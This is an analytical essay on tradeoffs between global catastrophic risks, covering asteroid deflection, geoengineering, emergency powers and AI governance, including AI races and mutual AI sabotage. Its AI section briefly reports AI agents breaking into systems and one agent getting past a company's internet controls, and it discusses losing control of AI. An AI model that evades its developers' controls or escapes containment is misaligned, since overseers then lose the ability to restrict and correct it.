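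The calculation also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. If the first would kill 1 billion people and the second 4 billion, cutting the first risk by five percentage points would save 50 million lives on average. A rise of 1.25 points in the second risk would cancel that gain. The policy would then stop helping when the second risk passed 11.25%, rather than 15.3%.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

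If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, a spacecraft could ram it, or fly beside it for years and pull it off course with the spacecraft's slight gravity. Another option is to set off a nuclear device nearby. The heat would vaporise one side of the asteroid, and the escaping material would push it the other way. NASA showed in 2022 that ramming can work, when its DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

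An asteroid needs only a tiny push to miss the Earth if the push comes early. Changing its speed by 2 centimetres per second shifts its position by about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With one year of warning, the push would have to be about ten times as strong. A NASA study rated nuclear explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it examined, according to *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, a 2015 article by Seth Baum, who runs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum wrote that a nuclear stockpile reserved for asteroids did not, at first glance, seem to get in the way of disarmament, and he thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

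Baum was less favourable to nuclear explosives after a longer analysis. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) concludes that if governments also use the other methods, they may need nuclear explosives only to prevent the largest and most imminent collisions, which would be terrible but are very rare.

Asteroid defence gives governments a reason to keep nuclear weapons, which could increase the danger from nuclear war. In 2014, US auditors reported that the agency in charge of American warheads was keeping some components for possible use against asteroids. Scientific American presented an earlier NASA report on deflection as a counterargument to calls for abolishing nuclear weapons. But it is unclear whether keeping more weapons increases the overall danger from war, because they would make a major war worse but might also deter one.

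Baum therefore reached no firm conclusion about the overall effect. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he judged, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk. Baum's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* (2021) again found that total risk might rise but the effect was hard to assess.

A rough calculation shows why more research may not settle the question. Suppose an asteroid big enough to end civilisation hits once every 500,000 years, nuclear explosives are the only option in one case out of ten, and they work half the time. They would then lower the yearly risk from asteroids by 1 in 10 million. If the yearly risk of an equally bad nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, the asteroid programme does more harm than good if it increases that risk by more than one part in ten thousand. Nobody could detect such a small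 change in the risk of war, or even tell whether the risk had risen or fallen.

The programme might also need tests. Osburg, Blanc and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense*, argue that engineers should test the whole system well before anyone needs it, since it would have to work reliably after years in space. But Palmer (2025) notes that a nuclear test on an asteroid would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and that a launch accident could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere.

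People could also misuse deflection technology. As *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* explains, anybody who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might be able to push one towards it, a worry that the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized in the 1990s. Nuclear explosions cause the most trouble for disarmament, but Toby Ord has suggested that they may be the hardest method to misuse in this way because they are too crude to steer an asteroid at a particular country.

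For now, a special stockpile would add little protection, because governments already have about 12,000 warheads and could adapt some of them if astronomers gave enough warning. The tradeoff would become serious if the nuclear-armed states were close to giving up their last weapons.

### Nuclear power and climate change

Nuclear reactors produce electricity with very low carbon emissions, but a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Global Catastrophes* (2020) describes this as one of the deep dilemmas in managing extreme risks.

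The size of each risk depends on where the reactor is and what it replaces. A new reactor in France cannot create another nuclear-armed state, because France already has nuclear weapons. An enrichment plant in a country with hostile neighbours is more worrying. The climate benefit is large if the reactor replaces coal and small if the country would otherwise have built wind farms.

Governments can also reduce the countervailing risk without giving up the reactors. In a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium. It now has four reactors and buys their fuel from abroad. Such an agreement is harder to reach with a country that wants an independent fuel supply or the ability to build a bomb quickly.

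### Solar geoengineering

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two because they leave a thin haze in the stratosphere. Aircraft could maintain a similar haze by spraying particles. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites estimates that this might cost as little as several billion dollars a year and be ready in about ten years. Spraying would also work fast, so it might cool the planet in time if scientists saw that a major ice sheet was about to collapse.

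The haze could damage the ozone layer and change rainfall, and it would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) finds that the direct effects on nature and farming are uncertain and vary by region, but that none currently looks like a global catastrophe. Some studies even project higher yields of maize, wheat and rice.

A sudden stop is still the greater danger, because the warming that the particles had been offsetting would return. About half the remaining particles would fall out of the stratosphere every eight months, so only an eighth would be left after two years without flights. In the simulations that Baum and colleagues describe, the planet then warms by around 2°C in a decade, ten times as fast as when they wrote. This rapid warming, called termination shock, would be more severe after a long programme if countries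 had kept emitting carbon dioxide during it.

### Who might start it

Spraying is so cheap that a single country could begin without anyone's permission. Baum and colleagues relay a scenario in which the island state of Tuvalu starts spraying to save itself from the rising sea, perhaps with money from a rich person whom one scholar nicknamed "Greenfinger". This would be an example of the unilateralist's curse.

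A programme like that might not last, because other countries could force Tuvalu to stop or Greenfinger could run out of money. But a short programme would have less time to build up hidden warming, so the shock would probably be milder. A programme with broad support would be harder to stop and could grow much larger, which would make an eventual failure worse.

Geoengineering could also cause conflict. Baum and colleagues imagine that countries in South Asia and Africa start spraying because they suffer most from the heat, while Russia objects because warming helps its farms and Arctic shipping. If a drought followed, nobody could easily prove whether the spraying had caused it. Tang and Kemp think such a dispute between great powers is the only plausible way geoengineering could trigger another global catastrophe. States might also develop ways to counteract each other's spraying.

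### The double catastrophe

Once a programme was hiding a lot of warming, every government would have a strong reason to keep it going. Baum and colleagues therefore consider a scenario in which a broad group of countries has been spraying for years when a pandemic or nuclear war destroys their ability to continue. The catastrophe would have to be worse than anything in modern history. They think neither the Second World War nor the First World War together with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because both left countries such as the United States with working industries.

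Suppose the cause is a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity and ends trade between regions. The survivors run out of fertiliser and fuel and have to farm by hand. People lived that way for most of history, so they could probably manage in a stable climate. But now the temperature rises by several degrees in a decade. A few days of extreme heat at the wrong time can ruin a harvest, and farmers no longer know which crops to plant and might not have the right seeds even if they did.

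After a nuclear war, smoke could first make the world much colder. Once the smoke and the particles cleared, the world would heat rapidly. Tang and Kemp found no study that had modelled the two effects together. They also name a severe solar storm as a possible cause, since it could disable satellites, aircraft and power grids for months.

Baum and colleagues stress that they are exploring possibilities. The survivors might adapt and rebuild, but the authors could not rule out extinction.

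They also propose a rule for deciding whether to spray. It counts only the chance that civilisation is permanently destroyed, on the grounds that this loss would far outweigh all others. In simplified form, geoengineering is worthwhile if:

a > b × c

Here a is the chance that climate change alone would permanently destroy civilisation, b is the chance of another catastrophe that would stop the spraying, and c is how much the returning heat would add to the chance that civilisation never recovers.

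If a is 1%, b is 5% and c is 10%, then b × c is 0.5% and spraying makes the world safer. If b is 20% instead, b × c is 2% and spraying makes the world more dangerous. Nobody knows any of these numbers well. In one model that Tang and Kemp cite, the risk of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, or 36% over 50 years. At 0.1% a year, the 50-year risk would be 5%.

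Under the rule, no one should spray if climate change is very unlikely to destroy civilisation for good, even if spraying would save hundreds of millions of people from heat and hunger. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that future leaders might find this hard to accept and spray anyway. They suggest it could be wise not to develop the technology at all, to avoid the temptation. But a desperate country might then start spraying without knowing how to do it safely.

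### Could termination be made unlikely?

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people had exaggerated the danger of termination shock. They estimated that stopping a geoengineering programme would cause such a shock only if the programme was masking more than about 0.3°C of warming. Even then, the particles already in the air would allow several months to resume flights. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and equipment so that a disaster in one place would not end the programme. A government that disliked geoengineering could phase it out over decades.

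Others have added that spraying is so cheap that the world's largest economies could still afford it after losing three-quarters of their income.

Tang and Kemp reply that these arguments assume governments will behave sensibly in a disaster. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one estimate put the benefit of three billion extra vaccine doses at $17.4 trillion and the cost at no more than $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. After a nuclear war, governments would be busy feeding people and might not trust each other enough to restart a shared programme. Tang and Kemp also doubt that countries would use geoengineering to offset only a little warming, because countries are most likely to turn to it when the climate is already in crisis.

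Parker and Irvine have the better argument about ordinary disasters, because a hurricane or a terrorist attack could not destroy aircraft on several continents at once. Spare aircraft would be much less help after a catastrophe that disabled most of the world's industry, and no past event can show how quickly governments would recover from one. The disagreement matters mainly for large programmes, because a programme that masked only 0.3°C of warming would do little harm if it ended suddenly. Such a small programme would not do much to prevent dangerous warming, however.

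Tang and Kemp conclude that geoengineering makes the likely outcomes milder and the worst outcomes worse, but they do not say whether it is more dangerous than climate change overall. A limited programme alongside deep cuts in emissions would lower both dangers, though later governments might be tempted to expand it. Some economists expect fear of geoengineering to push countries to cut emissions, while others expect geoengineering to make them complacent.

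### Measures that lower several risks at once

Some measures avoid these tradeoffs. Food reserves would save lives after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, all of which could block sunlight. They would also help if a pandemic stopped shipping. Baum and Barrett recommend spare capacity in supply chains and ways of growing food locally for the same reason. Such measures would help in any catastrophe that didn't kill everybody at once.

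Better communication between governments can also help with several threats. A direct line between Washington and Beijing could carry warnings about a missile test, a leaked virus or an AI agent that has broken into a military network. Officials would need to know whom to ask about each, but they would not need three separate lines.

A government can see that measures against several catastrophes are useful without knowing exactly how likely each catastrophe is, but agencies that each deal with a single threat may spend too little on them. Suppose a $6 billion food reserve lowers the risk of mass starvation from nuclear war by 0.03 percentage points, from volcanic eruptions by 0.02 and from pandemics by 0.01, or 0.06 in total. If the nuclear agency can get a reduction of 0.04 by spending the same money on something else, it will reject the reserve. The volcano and pandemic agencies may do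 the same, even though the reserve is the best use of the money for the country as a whole.

The alternative, which Baum and Barrett call integrated assessment, is to compare measures by their effect on all the major risks together and look for the best combination within a budget.

An integrated assessment would still need estimates for any measure that involves a tradeoff. Baum and Barrett give the example of advanced AI, which might prevent other catastrophes or cause one. Even measures that look harmless can have drawbacks. During the Cold War, some critics feared that if one side started a large shelter programme, the other would think it was preparing to fight.

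### When the response does harm

Fear of a catastrophe can lead governments to do dangerous things. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this "response risk" and think that existential risk researchers have paid too little attention to it.

Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders use an emergency to take powers that they later keep. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act became part of the basis for a huge surveillance system. The danger of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Cremer and Kemp fear that leaders could use the threat of extinction to justify even more extreme measures, such as constant surveillance of everyone.

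Emergency powers may not even work. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had used more emergency powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but governments may use such powers when they already expect a disaster to go badly, and a statistical study can't easily separate that from the effect of the powers themselves.

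Cremer and Kemp also criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which measures a catastrophe mainly by the loss of a vast future population, perhaps spread across space. Nick Bostrom has calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of 10^54 future lives, the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people today. Cremer and Kemp object that this reasoning could seem to justify almost any sacrifice, and that the probabilities are little more than guesses. They also think that followers of the approach assume new technology is inevitable, and so neglect the possibility of banning dangerous inventions.

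They propose more democracy, with assemblies of ordinary citizens discussing which risks are worth taking and a wider range of people studying catastrophic risk. They expect voters to reject plans that would sacrifice many living people for a speculative future.

One objection is that scholars who explore an idea are not putting it into practice. Cremer and Kemp answer that these scholars already advise governments and have influenced a report by the UN secretary-general. Another objection is that banning a technology is harder than Cremer and Kemp suggest. Their example of success is the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which came after the United States had seeded clouds to prolong the monsoon in Vietnam. But armies lost little by giving up a weapon they could hardly aim. Countries that joined a ban on advanced AI would have to give up much more.

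Some of their evidence for democracy is also disputed. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that seems to show that diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and has no bearing on real groups of people. Voters can also support a policy that creates a countervailing risk. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided, with wide public support, to close its nuclear power stations, and it burned more coal than it would have otherwise. Even a citizens' assembly that is representative of people alive today cannot include future generations.

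These replies don't remove the danger of emergency powers. A government that has only days to contain a virus cannot wait for an assembly, but its parliament could put an expiry date on any new powers and review how officials use them. These safeguards may not be enough. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act had expiry dates from the start, and Congress kept extending them until 2020.

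## How does governing AI change the risks of war, pandemics and concentrated power?

Rules about AI also affect other risks. If governments slow AI development, safety researchers gain time, but doctors may wait longer for software that helps them stop an epidemic. If a government hurries to stay ahead of a rival, it may be safer from that rival but more likely to have an accident. These risk-risk tradeoffs are like those over nuclear power and geoengineering, but they are harder to assess because AI changes so quickly that a careful study can be out of date by the time it is published.

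In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts how likely various risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts put the chance at 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentrated power and 17% for competition between developers or states. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimates fell to 12%, 11% and 7%.

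These numbers look alarming partly because the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. That is a hundredth of the lowest financial threshold that Sundaram and Mani list. Different experts may also have imagined different precautions, since the survey described them in only one sentence. Still, the answers suggest that experts think competition is dangerous and that governments and companies could reduce the danger.

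### AI in nuclear warning and command

A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, decide whether the signal is real and reach the president, who must choose a response. AI could speed up the first two steps by comparing data from many satellites and radars at once, giving the president more time to think. But if AI also lets the enemy's forces act faster, the president may have to decide sooner and lose that extra time.

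AI could also make officers too confident in a warning. Suppose a system examines a million suspicious signals, only one of which is a real attack. If it recognises a real attack 99% of the time and mistakes one harmless signal in 10,000 for an attack, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. If better AI cuts false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless signals, there will still be about ten for every real alarm. But officers who have hardly ever seen a false alarm may be more likely to believe the next one.

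Stanislav Petrov dismissed the false alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would be far larger. A system trained only to recognise launches would not take the expected size of an attack into account. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the strategist Kenneth Payne's similar view that an AI that assumed its opponents were perfectly rational might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

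An enemy could also mislead the system on purpose. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) reports that former military officials and others fear the "poisoning" of nuclear decision-making by false data, which could lead to a hasty launch.

Weaker states may be the most tempted to automate nuclear launches. If their leaders expect to die in a first strike, an automatic response makes their threat to retaliate more believable. The Soviet Union built a system nicknamed the "dead hand" for this purpose, although most accounts say officers in a bunker still had to carry out the launch.

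AI could weaken deterrence without being connected to a nuclear command system. It could search satellite images for mobile missile launchers or ocean noise for submarines. If better tracking halved the share of a state's warheads that would survive an attack, the state would need twice as many warheads to keep the same deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking even if the attacker had AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make a government quick to launch in a crisis.

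The same image analysis could help inspectors count silos and notice new ones. Arms control faces a difficult tradeoff here, because software that checks compliance with a treaty can also help plan an attack. China would have particular reason to object, since its forces survive partly by staying hidden.

### What governments have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had never before made one jointly with the United States. The Lima statement isn't binding and provides no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, which a president would still make even if an AI system assessed that missiles were coming and he or she had five minutes to act and little chance to question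 the assessment.

A year later the UN General Assembly went further with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The table compares the vote on this resolution with two votes on military AI in general, using the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025 and its *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* for 2024.

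| Text | For | Against | Abstained | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, full Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

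Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but China, India and Pakistan, voted against the nuclear text. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text on military AI, said the 2025 version could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare sees the US vote on the nuclear text as part of the same outlook, which fits Donald Trump's aim of winning an AI race. Britain, France and the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they may have objected to the text's wider demand or to the UN making it.

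Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. That divide remained a year later. India, which has nuclear weapons, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). But none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the December conference where 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control, Sakshi's *ఏఐ చేతికి అణు బాంబులు.. 75 దేశాల ఆందోళన!* reports.

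States also disagree about civilian AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a UN committee approved a draft on governing it on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Russia proposed the draft, and the Russian news site CNews reports that it opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. Western governments particularly resisted the parts on sharing technology. The draft expressly excludes military uses, so it would not address the dangers described above.

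Verification would be hard even if all nine nuclear-armed states agreed on a rule, because an inspector cannot tell how much a general relies on a computer's advice as easily as they can count the warheads on a missile. Governments could more easily promise to require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor before treating a warning as real. Each could adopt this rule without waiting for the others, because it would also protect them from their own mistakes.

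### AI and biological weapons

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that represented the skills needed to make a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

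So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the effect could plausibly have been anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

A small advantage at each step can compound. If a project has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. Raising each chance to 60% brings it to about 8%. But building a real weapon would involve further obstacles that this trial didn't test, and AI may be unable to help with some of them.

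The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October. Developers' own tests are more recent. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim about well-resourced actors is consistent with the trial, because a skilled team may know how to use advice that a beginner cannot follow. However, the report is a company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests.

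AI could also strengthen defences. In October 2025 Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software that DNA companies use to screen orders often missed them. Before publishing, the scientists worked with screening companies to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They needed the same kind of AI to find the weakness, so a ban on such research would have left it in place.

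A vaccine can take months to become available even when it is designed quickly. Moderna chose the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved very little of that time. To gain more from AI, governments would also need faster trials and spare factories.

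This favours selective rules over a general slowdown in biological AI. A company can give vetted vaccine researchers access to abilities that it withholds from the public, though not if anyone can download the model. DNA screening and tests of new models would add protection. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, warns that governments are weakening such safeguards just as AI spreads skills once confined to a few state laboratories. The trial suggests that beginners had not gained those skills by mid-2025, but it cannot show whether they have since.

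### Does an AI race make everyone less safe?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would create three dangers. A country could lose the race. The two could go to war because one feared the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. People could also lose control of the AI because each side had cut back on safety work to save time. Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams shows how rivalry can increase the pressure to cut back on safety work.

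A race could also concentrate power inside the winning country. Rulers have always needed other people's help, which gives those people a chance to refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, and the coup collapsed. A force of robots controlled by one person might carry out such an order. A government that hurried to build such a force might have no time to decide who should control it, and secrecy would keep its parliament from raising the question.

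Some people think these dangers are a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a clear lead because a country that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. He also feared that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. In a democracy, by contrast, courts, elections and a free press give people some ways to restrain whoever controls AI.

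Anthropic's policy supports part of his argument. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to press reports, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A safety-conscious developer may therefore be more willing to stop when it is ahead.

But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, and point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. China might also act before the United States finishes. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack first and then either accepts American rules or loses a confrontation with acceptable losses.

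Leads in AI may also be short. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such gaps can widen again, as the one between closed and open-weight models did in September 2026. But a country that weakens its safety rules to gain a few months may still have weak rules after its lead is gone. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but this is less convincing because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

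This example uses invented numbers to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that if both governments proceed carefully, there is a 5% chance that people lose control of AI and, if they keep control, a 40% chance that the rival wins. If one government races, the risk of losing control rises to 15%, but its rival's chance of winning falls to 20%. If both race, the risk of losing control stays at 15% and the rival's chance returns to 40%. The table gives the expected harm to one government, on a scale where 100% is the harm from certain loss of control.

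| Who races | If a rival's victory is half as bad as losing control | If it is equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 43% |
| This government only | 23.5% | 32% |
| Both | 32% | 49% |

If a rival's victory is only half as bad as losing control of AI, racing alone barely helps, and it backfires once the rival responds. If the two are equally bad, racing alone looks attractive, but both governments end up worse off if both race. The case for racing is strongest if the rival's victory would be terrible and the rival cannot speed up in response. Few people know enough about China's AI programme to be sure that it couldn't speed up.

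The United States and China may not be racing for the same thing. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. They worry that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. China may have unannounced plans, but that is a reason to collect better intelligence before acting as if the race were certain.

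### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to restrain a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each government would know this and hold back. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

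A rival would probably begin by spying on the project. It could then quietly corrupt the training of a model, or attack the power supply and cooling of a data centre. Bombing the data centre would be a last resort. One proposal to keep a dispute from growing into a larger war is that governments make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, and build data centres away from cities.

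Past attacks on nuclear programmes are precedents for sabotaging AI projects. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. None of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's bomb programme in the early 1960s, before China's first test, but decided against it. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre today would be much riskier than any of these precedents because both countries have nuclear weapons.

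Detection is harder than it was during the Cold War. Satellites can find a large data centre, but not a better training method or an algorithm that makes the chips more productive. The plan also needs a clear threshold for action. A missile launch is fairly easy to recognise, but an AI project that could give its owner permanent dominance may look like one that improves office software. Governments will attack harmless projects if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, AI that improves itself quickly may pass it before anybody can respond.

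The sabotage also has to work. A government with a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous project in time and a 50% chance of then disabling it would stop the project only 35% of the time. A rival that expects to dominate the world might accept those odds. It could also keep copies of the model elsewhere or move its data centres underground. Policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work.

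Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since even a 35% chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might encourage a government to negotiate. They can add that covert sabotage would be less dangerous than an open attack. But a victim could mistake sabotage for the first stage of a wider war, especially if the same network served its armed forces. The threat of sabotage would be safer if it were used to get governments to accept inspections than if it replaced inspections.

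Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that if scientists persuade governments that superintelligence is dangerous, governments might take more care with their own AI but become more willing to attack a rival's. For now, most leaders seem to regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about safety but also unlikely to start a war over it. People who warn governments about the danger therefore have good reason to propose a way to cooperate at the same time.

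### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match this. Neither company promised to slow down on its own.

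The main reason for pacing AI development is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic estimated, partly using its own models as judges, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If it takes six months to test a new system properly, testers can keep up with a better system every year, but with one every three months they fall further behind at each release. The summer's break-ins by AI agents added to the urgency. In September OpenAI paused much of its work on its most capable models after another agent got past its internet controls, so a company can stop when it wants to.

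Rendall and colleagues describe proposals for stronger limits, such as a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI and an international body with a monopoly on developing it. Some people reject even a modest slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and Trump insisted, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Critics of a slowdown fear that it would delay defences. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can also find the flaws that the hospital needs to fix. If leading companies stopped training new models for a year while open-weight models caught up, attackers would gain abilities while defenders' tools got no better. However, a pause in training could still allow people to use existing models. Hospitals could spend the year fixing flaws that today's models can find, which would make the next generation less dangerous.

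A slowdown could also drive work into secret projects. These would be difficult to hide now, because the largest AI data centre uses nearly a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. If the number falls by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 1,200 in four years. Rendall and colleagues accept that such improvements would eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Monitoring data centres could therefore work for several years, but not forever.

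Those who obey a slowdown might also fall behind those who don't. This is a serious problem if a company or country stops alone, but less so if the leaders agree to slow down together and can check that the others comply, or if each promises to slow down only while the others do. A company with a six-month lead could also spend three months on extra testing and still be ahead. But secrecy makes leads hard to measure, so a cautious company may assume it has none.

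Ending a pause could be dangerous too. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, they could train a much more powerful system as soon as it ended. Warming would similarly return quickly if solar geoengineering stopped. Governments could reduce the jump in AI capability by raising the limit gradually, or by limiting the number of chips as well as their use.

The people who enforce the rules could also pose a risk. To find every secret project, they might want to track chips, inspect private computers and watch what researchers publish, the kind of surveillance Cremer and Kemp warn about. An international body with the only superintelligence could become impossible to control.

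A few companies and governments already control the most capable AI systems, so leaving AI ungoverned would not avoid concentrated power. Governing AI is partly a matter of deciding who can restrain these companies and governments. Inspectors don't need the right to run a company's models to check its chips and safety tests, and a law can require them to report to several countries or to a parliament. But they might miss a well-hidden project that a more intrusive agency would catch.

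Some safety measures avoid most of these problems. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. No government gains when its rival loses control of its AI, but sharing a method would bring less benefit if it also made AI more useful, because the rival could then move faster.

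## Should negotiations on different threats be tied together?

A government loses little by sharing a method of keeping AI under control, so it may not ask for much in return. It would lose more by making other concessions. China would give up some secrecy if it let inspectors count its missiles, and the United States would give up some protection if it limited its missile defences. Neither is likely to do this without getting something in return, but each might do it in exchange for the other's concession.

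Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement or behaviour on another. It can produce deals that would otherwise be impossible. It can also allow a dispute over one subject to halt talks on another, as when China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

### How a package can succeed where separate deals fail

Strong countries have often used linkage to pressure weaker ones. In 1971, the Nixon administration got Japan to limit its textile exports after tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had held since 1945. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known proposals for linkage looked like attempts to use power from one field in another. But they argued that linkage, like trade,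 could also benefit both sides if each government gave way on the issue that mattered less to it and got its way on the one that mattered more.

Suppose country A wants inspectors to visit country B's missile bases. The inspections would benefit A by 5 units but harm B by 2, because B's missiles would be easier to find in a war. B wants A to limit its missile defences, which would benefit B by 6 and harm A by 3. B would refuse the first deal by itself, and A would refuse the second. If they sign both, A gains 2 and B gains 4.

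The example could also include country C, an ally of A that hosts some of A's interceptors and can veto any limits on them. C would gain 1 from the inspections but lose 4 from the weaker defences, so it would block the package.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| Limits on missile defence | −3 | +6 | −4 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 | −3 |
| Both, plus concessions to C | +1 | +3 | +1 |

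The last row shows how A and B could win C over. B might move its short-range missiles away from C's border, and A might sell C fighter aircraft at a discount. If each concession lowers the payoff of the country that makes it by 1 and raises C's by 2, all three countries gain.

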